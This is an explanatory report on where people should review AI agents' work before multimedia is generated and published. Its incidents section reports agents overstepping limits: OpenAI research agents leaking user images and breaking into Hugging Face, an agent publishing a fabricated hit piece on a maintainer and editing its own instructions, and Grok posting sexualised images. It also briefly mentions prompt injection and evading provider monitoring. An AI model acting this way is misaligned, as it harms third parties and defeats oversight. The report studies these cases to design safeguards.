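# Human review before AI agents generate and publish multimedia

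## How a multimedia agent works and where a person can review it

An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and then waits, an agent can search the web, open files, run programs, fill in forms and send messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI video production, similarly defines an agent as a decision process with a goal that selects actions based on what it observes and uses their outcomes to guide later decisions.

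A multimedia task produces work that combines text, images, audio, video or web pages. *A Versatile Multimodal Agent for Multimedia Content Generation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most generative models do only one part of such a task. A person who wanted a narrated video therefore had to run an image generator, a voice generator and an editing program in turn, and saw each intermediate file. An agent can connect these steps and also publish the result. This removes the points at which a person would have seen the work, unless the system's designer restores some of them.

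A review point is a moment when the agent stops until a person approves, changes or rejects what it proposes. How many review points an agent needs, and where, depends on convenience and also on safety, since agents have already published harmful material that nobody had reviewed.

### One request, from start to post

Suppose the press officer of a town museum uses a single request to ask an agent to make a 60-second video about the museum's exhibition on the cotton mill, with pictures from the web and a synthetic voice, and post it to the museum's account. The press officer is the requester, meaning the person who gives the agent its task. The video can also affect people who didn't request it, including the photographer whose picture appears in it, the people in that picture, and visitors who plan a trip around the dates in the narration.

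The request leaves a lot unspecified. The museum might have two exhibitions on the mill, one that closed last spring and one that opens next month, with far more web pages about the older one. If the agent picks the older one, the video will be useless even if every later stage goes well. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose lead agent first judges whether the task is clear and asks the user a question if it is not. This helps only if the agent notices the ambiguity.

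Next the agent browses for pictures and facts. It may find a photograph of the mill floor in 1931 on a local history site, with a credit line that names the photographer but grants no permission to reuse the image. If the photograph shows people, there is also the question of whether they consented. According to Fan and colleagues, current systems leave it to the user to find out whether a person whose likeness is stored in the system agreed to its reuse in other projects. Facts from the web can be out of date, and a page may contain text meant to mislead the agent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single stream of observations can mix the user's wishes with deceptive prompts and text that an attacker controls.

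One defence is to fix in advance which sources may support a claim. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a system that produces software guides. It uses videos and forum threads to help choose topics and tone, but every published claim must trace back to official documentation. It halts if its source scanner fails and a general web search takes over, because such a substitution once produced a briefing that looked authoritative but missed a directly relevant topic. For the museum, the exhibition catalogue could serve as the official documentation.

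The agent then makes a plan. For video, Fan and colleagues distinguish the script, the breakdown into shots and tasks, and the camera and staging of each shot, and they note that changes at higher levels affect more of what follows. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built writes its plan as a list of tool calls, each with its inputs and file formats. Its plans for turning several images into a video averaged roughly eight to eleven calls. In the museum's case, a false statement is also likely to enter the narration during planning. The voice generator will read out whatever is in the script, so if the agent writes that the mill opened in 1847 when the catalogue lists 1874, the narration will give the wrong year.

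Generation adds errors that were not in the plan. The synthetic voice may mispronounce the founder's name. If the agent found no picture of a loom, it may generate one of a type the mill never owned. Fan and colleagues observe that checking a prompt can catch a missing requirement, but finding what went wrong during synthesis requires inspecting the generated footage.

During editing, the agent places pictures, voice, music and subtitles on a timeline. A valid editing command can still act on the wrong few seconds and, for example, put the founder's name under someone else's portrait. One change can also require others, since a new take may alter the cut and a retimed cut may need new audio.

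The last step is publication. The browser in the museum's office may hold logins for the museum, the town council and the press officer herself, so the agent can post from the wrong account. It can also post when it should not. Chen and colleagues use the instruction "draft, do not send" as an example of a constraint that an agent may lose after dozens of intermediate steps while it continues to work productively. The technology does not force a pause before publication. In one documented example in the survey by Fan and colleagues, a manager program coordinates separate agents for script, scenes, images, video, editing and upload, so uploading is just the next task after editing.

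### Three places to stop

A specification is an explicit, editable description of what the agent should make, such as an outline, a shot list or a list of objects and their attributes. In specification-first generation, the agent starts generating only after a person has seen and accepted the specification. For the museum, it could be a single page with the exhibition's title and dates, the full text of the narration, each picture with its source and the permission to use it, and the account where the video will be posted.

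How well the press officer can judge a specification depends greatly on its form. A list of tool calls would give the officer almost nothing to judge. In Magentic-UI, the plan consists of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit before accepting. Mozannar and colleagues knew that a program would allow more flexible plans, but chose ordinary language because users would find a program harder to understand. However, a plan of actions ("find five pictures, write a script") does not describe the product, so the press officer could accept it without learning what the script will claim. An outline, which the operator approves in the system that Hernandez and colleagues describe, comes closer to describing the product. A full script comes closer still, and an educator reviews one in the teaching-video system of *When Saying No Makes Better Videos* (2026) before automated measures assess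 the video itself.

Action approval is a person's consent to one proposed action, such as an upload, before the agent carries it out. Designers usually reserve it for actions with serious or lasting effects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action. It also recommends checking actions that affect external systems or other people more closely than purely local ones. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) likewise asks organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

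Publication approval is a person's consent to release one exact finished item to a named place and audience. Upload approval is consent to an operation on a file, though a single click can give both. Someone who approves "upload mill_final.mp4" may not have watched the file or know which account will receive it. If an agent trims two seconds from a video after publication approval, that approval does not cover the new version.

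Google's *The new era of browsing* describes Chrome's browsing agent, auto browse, as pausing for confirmation or handing over to the user for tasks such as posting on social media. 9to5Google (2026) reports that the user has to press the post button. Pressing it is always an action approval, but it is also a publication approval only if the user has first examined the item and its destination.

The museum's possible errors fall at different review points:

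| Error | Stage where it arises | Earliest review point that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The video covers last spring's exhibition | Request | Specification |
| The 1931 photograph lacks permission | Browsing | Specification, if it lists sources and permissions |
| The narration gives 1847 for 1874 | Plan | Specification, if it contains the full script |
| The voice mispronounces the founder's name | Generation | Publication approval |
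| A name appears under the wrong portrait | Editing | Publication approval |
| The video goes to the council's account | Publication | Approval of the upload, if the request shows the account |

Review could reveal errors, but it won't necessarily do so. The press officer may overlook 1847 in the script, and she cannot tell from a specification that a credit line is false.

### Checking only the result, or holding a stop button

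Many agents offer none of these stops by default. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confirm-at-end, in which the user checks only the final result, from intermediate confirmation, in which the user checks at chosen steps during the run. Whether confirm-at-end allows review before publication depends on how the task ends. If it ends with a finished file, the final check can serve as publication approval. If it ends with a post, as the museum's does, the press officer makes her final check when the public can already see the post.

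A stop button requires nothing from the user until they press it, and it may be enough for somebody who is watching. But it does not create a review point, since the agent carries on unless the user intervenes. Zhou and colleagues call such controls reactive, meaning that they are used when the user notices a problem or when the agent gets stuck because it lacks a password or some other detail. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes a user who approves consequential actions from one who only observes and whose only means of involvement are activity logs and an emergency off switch.

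So an off switch doesn't help if the press officer starts the run and goes to lunch. Closing her laptop may not stop the run either. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a task that its agent Gemini Spark runs in a remote browser can continue after the user closes the device.

### Why publication differs from generation

An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects. Generating a bad draft is almost reversible. The museum loses some computing time and a little money, but it can delete the file, and nobody outside the museum is harmed. Publishing is harder to reverse because other people can copy what they see. The press officer can delete the post from the museum's account, but not the copies that viewers have downloaded, recorded or passed on, and a visitor who has noted the wrong opening date may never see the correction.

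Chen and colleagues make this point more generally about agents that operate real software. A mistake in a conversation often remains text, but the same mistake in a live system can delete a file or leak a secret. They add that the technical size of an action is a poor guide to its consequences, since a single click can confirm a destructive operation. Clicking "post", for example, may be the smallest operation in the whole run, but it publishes the result.

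Publication also changes whom a mistake affects. Before publication, it mostly affects the requester, who chose to use the agent and can decide how much time to spend checking its work. Afterwards, it can affect the photographer or a family in the old picture, who had no say in that decision. As an intermediate step, if the platform accepts private uploads, the agent can upload the video for the museum's staff alone and wait for approval before making it public.

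### Why media take long to inspect

The press officer can read the script of a 60-second video, perhaps 150 words, in well under a minute, and can go straight to the date she doubts. Watching the video at normal speed takes the full 60 seconds. At 25 frames a second it contains 1,500 frames, any of which may show the wrong portrait, and a still frame contains none of the soundtrack. An approval window with a thumbnail and a file name therefore leaves out most of what the person is approving. Fan and colleagues similarly note that agents operating editing software through its screen cannot verify some effects from a static screenshot and may have to play the video back.

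Each correction adds viewing time because the new sentence may run longer than the old one and push the pictures out of sync. The press officer then has to rewatch more than the part she asked the agent to change.

Automatic checks can do some of this work, though they may examine only part of a video. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained receives three evenly spaced frames instead of the whole video, which for the museum would be about one frame every 20 seconds. It receives audio only as a transcript made by another model, and a transcript may well spell the founder's name correctly even if the voice mispronounced it. Fan and colleagues consider sparse frames sufficient for many checks of meaning, but say that brief motion defects and the timing of sound may need denser sampling, which costs more.

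### What a stop costs and what it saves

Each stop takes the requester's time and attention, but skipping one lets an error spread further. Zhou and colleagues describe the two extremes. Confirming every step keeps errors from spreading but can take the user as long as doing the work by hand, or longer. If the user confirms only at the end, they have little to do until something goes wrong, but may then have to run the whole task again. Frequent requests also lead to approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without examining them, and the stops still take time when this happens.

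Omitting a stop can make the wrong date harder to correct. In the script, the press officer only has to change one number. Once the agent has generated the narration, fixing it requires a new recording, perhaps a new cut, and another viewing. After publication, it also requires a public correction, and copies with the old date stay in circulation.

Hernandez and colleagues chose a compromise for their guides. After choosing the topic, the operator approves the outline before generation and the complete bundle before publication. Between approvals, the agent works from fixed defaults and may ask at most one consolidated question. A designer can also try to calculate the best moments to stop, as Zhou and colleagues do by looking for the schedule that gets the task done correctly in the least time. That objective suits a requester who suffers the consequences of her own mistakes, but it omits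 the photographer's loss, which isn't part of the time the museum spends.

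## Incidents in which agents published without review

Like the photographer in the museum example, real people have had no say in how carefully anyone checked posts that affected them. AI systems published their pictures, or attacks on them, and nobody reviewed the posts first. In judging each case, it helps to ask whether a person was present when the system published, whether that person would have seen the item before its release, and whether they would have objected to it. A review point can put the item in front of a person, but it prevents harm only if that person rejects it.

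### ChatGPT users' images on hosting sites

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had posted images from ChatGPT users on outside websites. In a statement quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), the company counted "53 instances to date" and said that the links were not publicly listed. An unlisted image does not appear in a hosting site's public galleries, but anyone with the link can open it.

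It is unclear what the agents were trying to do when they uploaded the images. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*, OpenAI said that the agents had sent training and evaluation data to third-party services when they shouldn't have, and that the company did not know at the time. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that OpenAI was already investigating its agents because some of them had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and had come to see that break-in as part of a wider pattern in which models use illegitimate strategies to get through difficult tasks. The agents may therefore have uploaded the images as a step in some other task. For example, an agent that needs a web address for a picture can get one by uploading it to a hosting site.

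The images came from users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. The Straits Times describes these users as having authorised that use, which overstates their consent, since the setting is on unless they turn it off. Even if they had authorised training, that would not cover posting the images, and OpenAI itself called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data".

The harm from the uploads is hard to establish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, explains that OpenAI removes account details before training and then filters out names, contact details and account numbers. But three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that the processed data may still contain personal details, and OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. Because of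 this processing, OpenAI cannot link the images back to accounts, so it cannot tell the affected users what happened. The hosting sites had removed most, but not all, of the images by the time of the disclosure.

No one at OpenAI was watching these uploads. If each one had required approval, the approver could have seen the picture, and OpenAI's later verdict suggests they would have refused. But a rule that required approval only before a finished product is released might never have applied, since nobody had asked the agents to release anything. To catch such cases, the rule has to cover any transfer of data to an outside site, whatever the agent's purpose.

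Approving every transfer may also be impractical in a research environment where agents work in bulk. OpenAI expects its review of past agent activity to take months. Training data should not leave the company at all, so a technical block would stop those transfers without anyone having to review them. OpenAI says the uploads happened before it strengthened the security of its research environment in August.

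The same kind of leak could happen outside a laboratory. Conrad Stosz of the research organisation Transluce told Mills that an agent with access to sensitive information could plausibly reveal some of it while following a business user's instruction. That user would at least be available to answer an approval request.

### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh, the victim in the second case, investigated it himself. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code. Coding agents had brought a surge of poor proposals, so matplotlib required any new code to have a human behind it who could show that they understood the change. In February 2026 an agent under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change meant to make the library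 faster, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent then published a hit piece about him, which he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts on his blog.

On 11 February the agent published a roughly 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh on its own website. The agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, claimed that he had rejected the code because he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. It also ignored the context. Shambaugh explains in his second post that he had set the task aside for new programmers to learn on, and that the maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, the agent later published an apology but kept proposing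 code changes to other projects.

The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. The figure is rough because it is his own impression of comments about himself. He already knew that the author was an AI agent and had the time and expertise to publish a reply quickly, advantages that most victims would lack.

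The affair also led to a second false publication when the news site Ars Technica ran an article about it with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* covers the withdrawal, and Ars Technica admitted that the quotations came from an AI tool. The tool's output had passed through a professional journalist before it reached the public. Invented quotations can look plausible, and a reviewer who doesn't compare them with the original has no reason to object.

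#### What the operator said

The person who ran the agent MJ Rathbun came forward anonymously in mid-February. The fourth post on The Shamblog reproduces parts of their statement. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on personal computers. The operator had the agent find and fix bugs in scientific software and propose the fixes to the projects. They called this a kind of social experiment.

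The operator had also told the agent to set up a website and blog frequently about its work, so that they could read updates there instead of receiving messages. Because the public blog was also the operator's log of the agent's activity, they had confirm-at-end review at best.

The agent did report back when somebody commented on its code. According to the operator, the usual reply was something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had an opportunity for review but declined it, and an agent's requests for guidance don't help if the standing answer is to stop asking.

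The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of their statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the denials on either side suggest that a "not" is missing. The operator says that after the agent reported the bad reception of its post, they told it only to act more professionally.

The statement includes the agent's SOUL.md, a text file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, and not to be an "asshole". The last instruction evidently did not prevent the attack. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is, with none of the usual tricks for getting a model to misbehave. A person who reviewed it in advance might well have approved it.

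The agent could edit this file too. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation to do so, and the operator says they don't know when some of the more combative lines appeared. The file also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, but this notice comes after the change, so the agent's standing instructions could gradually change without anyone's approval.

#### Whether the agent acted alone

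Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are his personal estimates, but he sets out his evidence for each.

The agent's activity on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, ran day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. The agent had also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have written them by hand. Its posts read like AI text, whereas the operator's statement contains spelling mistakes and uses a different style of apostrophe. The agent attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble.

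However, nobody can verify who the operator is, and there are no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub. The operator could have sent the agent a message at any time during the 59 hours. They also waited six days before coming forward and left the agent running throughout, which Shambaugh says does not suggest remorse over an accident.

The activity log shows continuous activity, which makes it very unlikely that a person was typing everything, but doesn't rule out a human order to attack Shambaugh, which would take only a few seconds to send. The third post on The Shamblog treats the continuous activity as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. Shambaugh is more careful in the Casualty Actuarial Society interview *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, where he says that somebody could have been steering the agent for part of the time, though clearly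 not for all of it.

If the operator's account is true, a rule requiring approval for every post would have put the text in front of them before publication, but they might not have rejected it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology to Shambaugh that is conditional on the "experiment" having harmed him. The attack also stayed online after the agent had apologised for it. It is unclear from the record whether someone this uninterested would have approved the post unread or rejected it because they finally had to make a decision.

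### Grok's image replies on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users asked it in public replies to alter photographs of other people, and it posted the altered images in the same threads. On 2 January 2026, Reuters reported a statement from Grok that lapses in safeguards had led to images on X of minors in minimal clothing.

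Grok was barely acting as an agent here, because it fulfilled a single request instead of choosing a long series of actions. The case still matters for review because Grok generated and published the image in one step. The user who typed the request didn't see the image until it was public, and the person in the photograph had no part in the exchange.

If X had added a preview and a "post" button, a user who asked Grok for a different background and got something indecent could have chosen not to post it. These steps would not have stopped a user who asked for an indecent picture, since the preview would have shown what they requested.

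### Error, indifference and intent

These cases differ in what the requester wanted. An error is something the requester would have rejected, such as the wrong date in the museum's video. Requester approval is well suited to catching errors because the requester wants the item to be right. It does not protect the victim when the requester intends the harm, because the person reviewing the item is the one who asked for it.

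By their own account, the operator of MJ Rathbun did not seek the attack but took little interest in whether the agent's posts harmed anybody. An approval step might help with such a requester because it forces them either to look at the post or to decide not to. It also makes it harder to say afterwards that nobody authorised the post.

| Case | Was a person present? | Would they have seen the item before release? | Would they have objected? |
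|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users' images | No | Only if each upload had needed approval | Very probably |
| MJ Rathbun, if the operator's account is true | Reachable by message, but barely supervising | Only if each post had needed approval | Unclear |
| MJ Rathbun, if the operator ordered the attack | Yes | Probably, if they had wanted to | No |
| Grok, if the user wanted a harmful image | Yes | No, but a preview could have shown it | No |

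Whether an operator directed the attack or the agent arrived at it unprompted matters a great deal when deciding where to put a review point. Mandatory approval might have stopped the post if the agent acted alone, but almost certainly would not have if the operator ordered it. From the victim's point of view, Shambaugh is fair to argue that the distinction makes little difference, because personalised harassment is now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way.

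When a requester is malicious, third parties are protected only if someone else can refuse the agent's work. Shambaugh could do this for Matplotlib, and he kept the agent's code out of the library. But his review did not extend to the website the agent controlled, where nobody could reject its post.

The company that provides the AI model can also refuse such requests. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude decline to write this kind of attack when asked through their own websites, while the OpenClaw agent produced one. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This makes it harder for a provider to notice a campaign made up of requests that are unremarkable individually. People can also run open models on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them. The remaining protections, such as removal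 by the hosting site and legal duties on those who publish synthetic media, mostly apply at or after publication.

Approval by the requester is still useful. Most people who ask an agent for a video presumably don't want to defame anybody, and the museum's press officer would want to catch a false claim about a living person. But a "post" button mainly protects the user from the agent, and whether it also protects the public depends on the user.

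### How often this happens

A few well-documented cases are little evidence of how common such events are. Responding to Shambaugh's story on the social network Mastodon, Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples. Without a systematic collection, which incidents become public depends on who notices a post and whether they can explain what happened.

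Many incidents may go unnoticed. OpenAI's figure of 53 images covers only those the company had identified by late September, with months of its review remaining. In the same month, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, an episode the company had not publicly disclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Shambaugh recognised that his attacker was an AI agent, but another victim might have taken it for an angry stranger and never reported an AI incident.

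A list of incidents compiled from press reports could omit real cases, but it could also include false ones, because people sometimes pose as agents. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and complains that agents are being overhyped. Its main example is Moltbook, a social network for agents, where it found a great deal of human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study's estimate that 54% of the activity there came from humans, though he notes that this may include people who merely prompted their agents.

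It is even harder to estimate how many incidents a review point would have prevented. The number is roughly *N* × *h* × *c*, where *N* is the number of items that agents publish without review, *h* is the share of them that are harmful, and *c* is the share of the harmful ones that a reviewer would stop. To use invented numbers, if agents published a million items and one in a thousand was harmful, a reviewer who stopped half of the harmful ones would prevent 500 incidents, but would have to review all million items. The incident reports don't provide real values for any of these variables. They document a few of the harmful items, but not the total, *N* × *h*.

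*c* is especially hard to estimate from incidents, because a successful review leaves nothing to report. If an operator had read the attack on Shambaugh and deleted the draft, Shambaugh and the public would never have heard of it. News coverage therefore consists almost entirely of cases in which nobody reviewed the item or the reviewer let it through. Approval fatigue probably also makes *c* fall as *N* rises.

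## Calculating when an agent should stop and ask

A designer can't work out from the incident reports how often an agent should stop, because the reports leave out every review that found nothing. A mathematical model can relate the chance of an error, the cost of a check and the cost of finding the error late, but somebody still has to supply the numbers.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Researchers worked on a simpler version of this problem long before today's agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that examined each email a user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

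To choose between these options, Horvitz compares their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

*p* × (value of acting when wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when unwanted).

The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. Acting and doing nothing are equally good at one threshold probability, and the program should act only if the probability that the user wants the action is higher. The threshold is *H* / (*H* + *B*), where *H* is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want the action and *B* is the benefit of acting when they do. An unwanted calendar window is a small nuisance, so LookOut could act on a fairly weak guess. If *H* is much larger than *B*, the threshold is close to 100%.

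Asking is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than simply doing what the user wanted. Suppose the museum's agent has finished the video and isn't sure whether the press officer wants it online today. The table gives invented losses, measured against the best choice in each situation:

| Agent's choice | Loss if she wants it posted | Loss if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 0 |
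| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Post | 0 | 9 |

If *p* is the probability that the post is wanted, the expected loss is 6*p* from doing nothing, 1 from asking and 9(1 − *p*) from posting. The agent should therefore do nothing if *p* is below about 17%, post if it is above about 89%, and ask in between. If the loss from an unwanted post were 100 instead of 9, the agent would have to be 99% sure the post was wanted before posting without asking.

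These thresholds vary with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse for a user who is concentrating on something else, while inaction is worse for a user in a hurry. LookOut let users set both thresholds. It could also do less when it was unsure. For example, if it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing an hour.

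Horvitz's account covers a single decision about what the user wants. A multimedia agent makes many decisions in a row, and it can carry out the task badly even when the user's goal is clear. An early mistake can also spoil later steps, so the harm from not asking depends on how long the agent continues before someone checks its work.

### Extending the calculation to many steps

Zhou and colleagues built a model for this longer problem after watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including image editing and travel booking. The participants mostly followed the same pattern. They checked whether the result matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they went through the agent's history from the beginning to find the problem, explained to the agent what it had done wrong, and waited while it redid the faulty step and everything after it.

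The model represents a task as a sequence of *N* steps. After each step, the work is either correct or incorrect, and it is correct only if every step so far has succeeded. Once a step fails, the work stays incorrect until the user intervenes. The system's only information about the work's current state is that it was correct when the user last verified it.

At each point the system can execute the next step or ask the user to verify the work. There is nothing to verify at the start, and after the last step verification is the only option. The aim is to choose the checks that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly.

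Let *T*[*i*, *j*] be the expected remaining time if the user has verified the work up to step *i* and will next check it after step *j*. With slightly simplified notation, the model's equation is

*T*[*i*, *j*] = Confirm(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × [Diagnose(*i*, *m*) + Correct(*m*) + Redo(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and:

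- Confirm(*j*) is the time the user takes to judge the work after step *j*.
- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that all steps from *i* + 1 to *j* succeeded, found by multiplying their individual success probabilities.
- *F*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* was the first to fail, meaning that the steps between *i* and *m* succeeded and *m* did not.
- Diagnose(*i*, *m*) is the time to inspect each step from *i* + 1 until the user reaches the faulty one.
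- Correct(*m*) is the time to tell the agent what to change.
- Redo(*m*, *j*) is the time the agent takes to repeat steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time still needed from a verified step *j* if the system makes the best choice of next check. In other words, it is the smallest *T*[*j*, *k*] over all later steps *k*.

If the work passes the check, the task continues from *j*. If it fails, the user bears the burden of diagnosis, correction and repeated steps, and the task continues from the last step known to be good. The equation leaves out the first run of each step because every schedule includes it.

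*T*[*i*, *j*] depends on the values for later steps, so Zhou and colleagues solve the problem backwards. No time remains after the final check, so *V*(*N*) is zero. From there they calculate the best check for someone who has verified everything except the last step, then everything except the last two, and so on to the start. This method, dynamic programming, finds the best schedule without trying every combination of checks. They leave out correction time because every error needs correcting no matter when the user finds it.

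### A two-step example

Suppose an agent writes a script and then records it. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. The last step comes first in the calculation. If the user has verified the script, the recording needs one confirmation, and there is a 10% chance of also having to diagnose it, redo it and check it again:

*T*[1, 2] = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *T*[1, 2])

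*T*[1, 2] appears on both sides because a failed recording puts the user back in the same position. Solving the equation gives 1.33 units.

If the user checks after each step, the script check costs one unit. There is a 90% chance of moving on to the recording and a 10% chance of repairing the script and starting again:

*T*[0, 1] = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *T*[0, 1]) = 2.67

If the user checks only at the end, there is again one confirmation to begin with. An error in the script, with a probability of 10%, takes one unit to diagnose and two to redo, because the agent has to record the new script as well. An error only in the recording, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, takes two units to diagnose and one to redo:

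*T*[0, 2] = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *T*[0, 2]) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33) = 1.88

At this level of reliability, the extra check isn't worth its cost. Repeating the calculation for other success rates gives:

| Success per step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 | 2.06 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 70% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.0 |

The better choice changes at a success rate of about 62%. These figures assume that the user keeps to the same schedule after an error. If the user can switch to the better schedule, as the full model allows, the figures for the worse schedule fall slightly, to 2.59 at a 90% success rate and 8.25 at 50%, but the better choice at each rate stays the same.

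With letters in place of the ones, the algebra reduces to a short rule. The check after the first step pays if

*c* < *r* × (1 − *p*)/*p* + *d* × (1 − *p*)

where *c* is the time to confirm, *r* the time to redo the second step, *d* the time to diagnose the first, and *p* the success rate. The term with *r* is the expected time spent repeating the second step because the first was wrong. The term with *d* is the time spent looking back through a correct first step to find an error in the second. An early check is therefore most useful if it is quick and the work that follows it is slow or unreliable.

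Simulations by Zhou and colleagues show the same tendencies over 16 steps. The best schedule had checks further apart when confirming took longer, and closer together when diagnosing or redoing took longer. When four consecutive steps were less reliable than the rest, it had more checks around those four. So a fixed interval, such as a check every five steps, can waste time on the easy parts of a task and leave the difficult parts unchecked.

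### How errors accumulate

The two-step example makes confirm-at-end look better than it often is, because most tasks are longer. For image editing, Zhou and colleagues used 12 steps that each succeed 91% of the time. If the steps are independent, all 12 succeed about 32% of the time (0.91¹²). To finish 90% of such tasks without an error, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.1% of the time.

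They considered these numbers realistic because agents completed only about 30% of tasks on recent multi-step benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Elsewhere in the paper, they put success rates for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 at 30% to 60%. They cite benchmarks including OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate ordinary desktop software.

Those figures are now out of date. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on the older OSWorld tasks, and the best agent system at 90.2%. The tasks take about 30 steps, so an 86% success rate corresponds to roughly 99.5% reliability per step if errors are independent.

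But longer tasks are still difficult. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in June by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older tasks but completed only 20.6% of the new ones in full. Accumulated errors could explain much of this drop. If an agent completes 83.5% of 30-step tasks, it should complete about 16% of tasks ten times as long. The new tasks are also harder in other ways, so the similarity between 16% and 20.6% may be partly luck.

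Opus 4.8 did better on the partial score, which gives credit for each part of a task done correctly, averaging 54.8%. Together, the two scores roughly test the assumption that one error spoils everything after it. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. If errors were independent and affected only one checkpoint each, an agent that finished 20.6% of tasks would pass about 94% of checkpoints. If the first error ruined all later checkpoints, the same agent would pass about 49%. The actual score of 54.8% is much closer to the second prediction, although large differences in difficulty between tasks could produce a similar pattern.

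According to *OSWorld 2.0*, each model also spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from and repairing its own mistakes. The paper found that agents guessed when they should have asked the user, which is the mistake Horvitz wanted to avoid.

On the 30 tasks that involved substantial editing of images, video, audio or 3D models, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 47.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 44.0%. These results are the most relevant to the museum, though none of the figures measures the quality of an agent's video.

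Later models have improved on the June results, but the size of the improvement is unclear. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard ranks Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.3% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.7%. It also lists a second result for that model at the same effort setting, with only 31.4% completed and no explanation for the difference. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% of tasks, with a partial score of 77.9%, but according to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, the company modified the tasks and the grading.

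OpenAI and Google report partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on an offline subset of the tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that improve by exploring unfamiliar software, reports that this subset contains 82 of the 108 tasks. The scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those for the full set. Still, no agent in these results finishes even half of the long tasks without an error.

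A designer also shouldn't put a benchmark score straight into the model, because the museum's software and requests will differ from those in the test. Zhou and colleagues suggest using benchmarks for a starting estimate and updating it with the agent's own record. For example, a designer might begin as though the agent had succeeded at a step nine times and failed once, a success rate of 90%. After two more failures, the estimate would fall to 9 out of 12, or 75%, and the model would schedule more checks.

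### When a mistake cannot be undone

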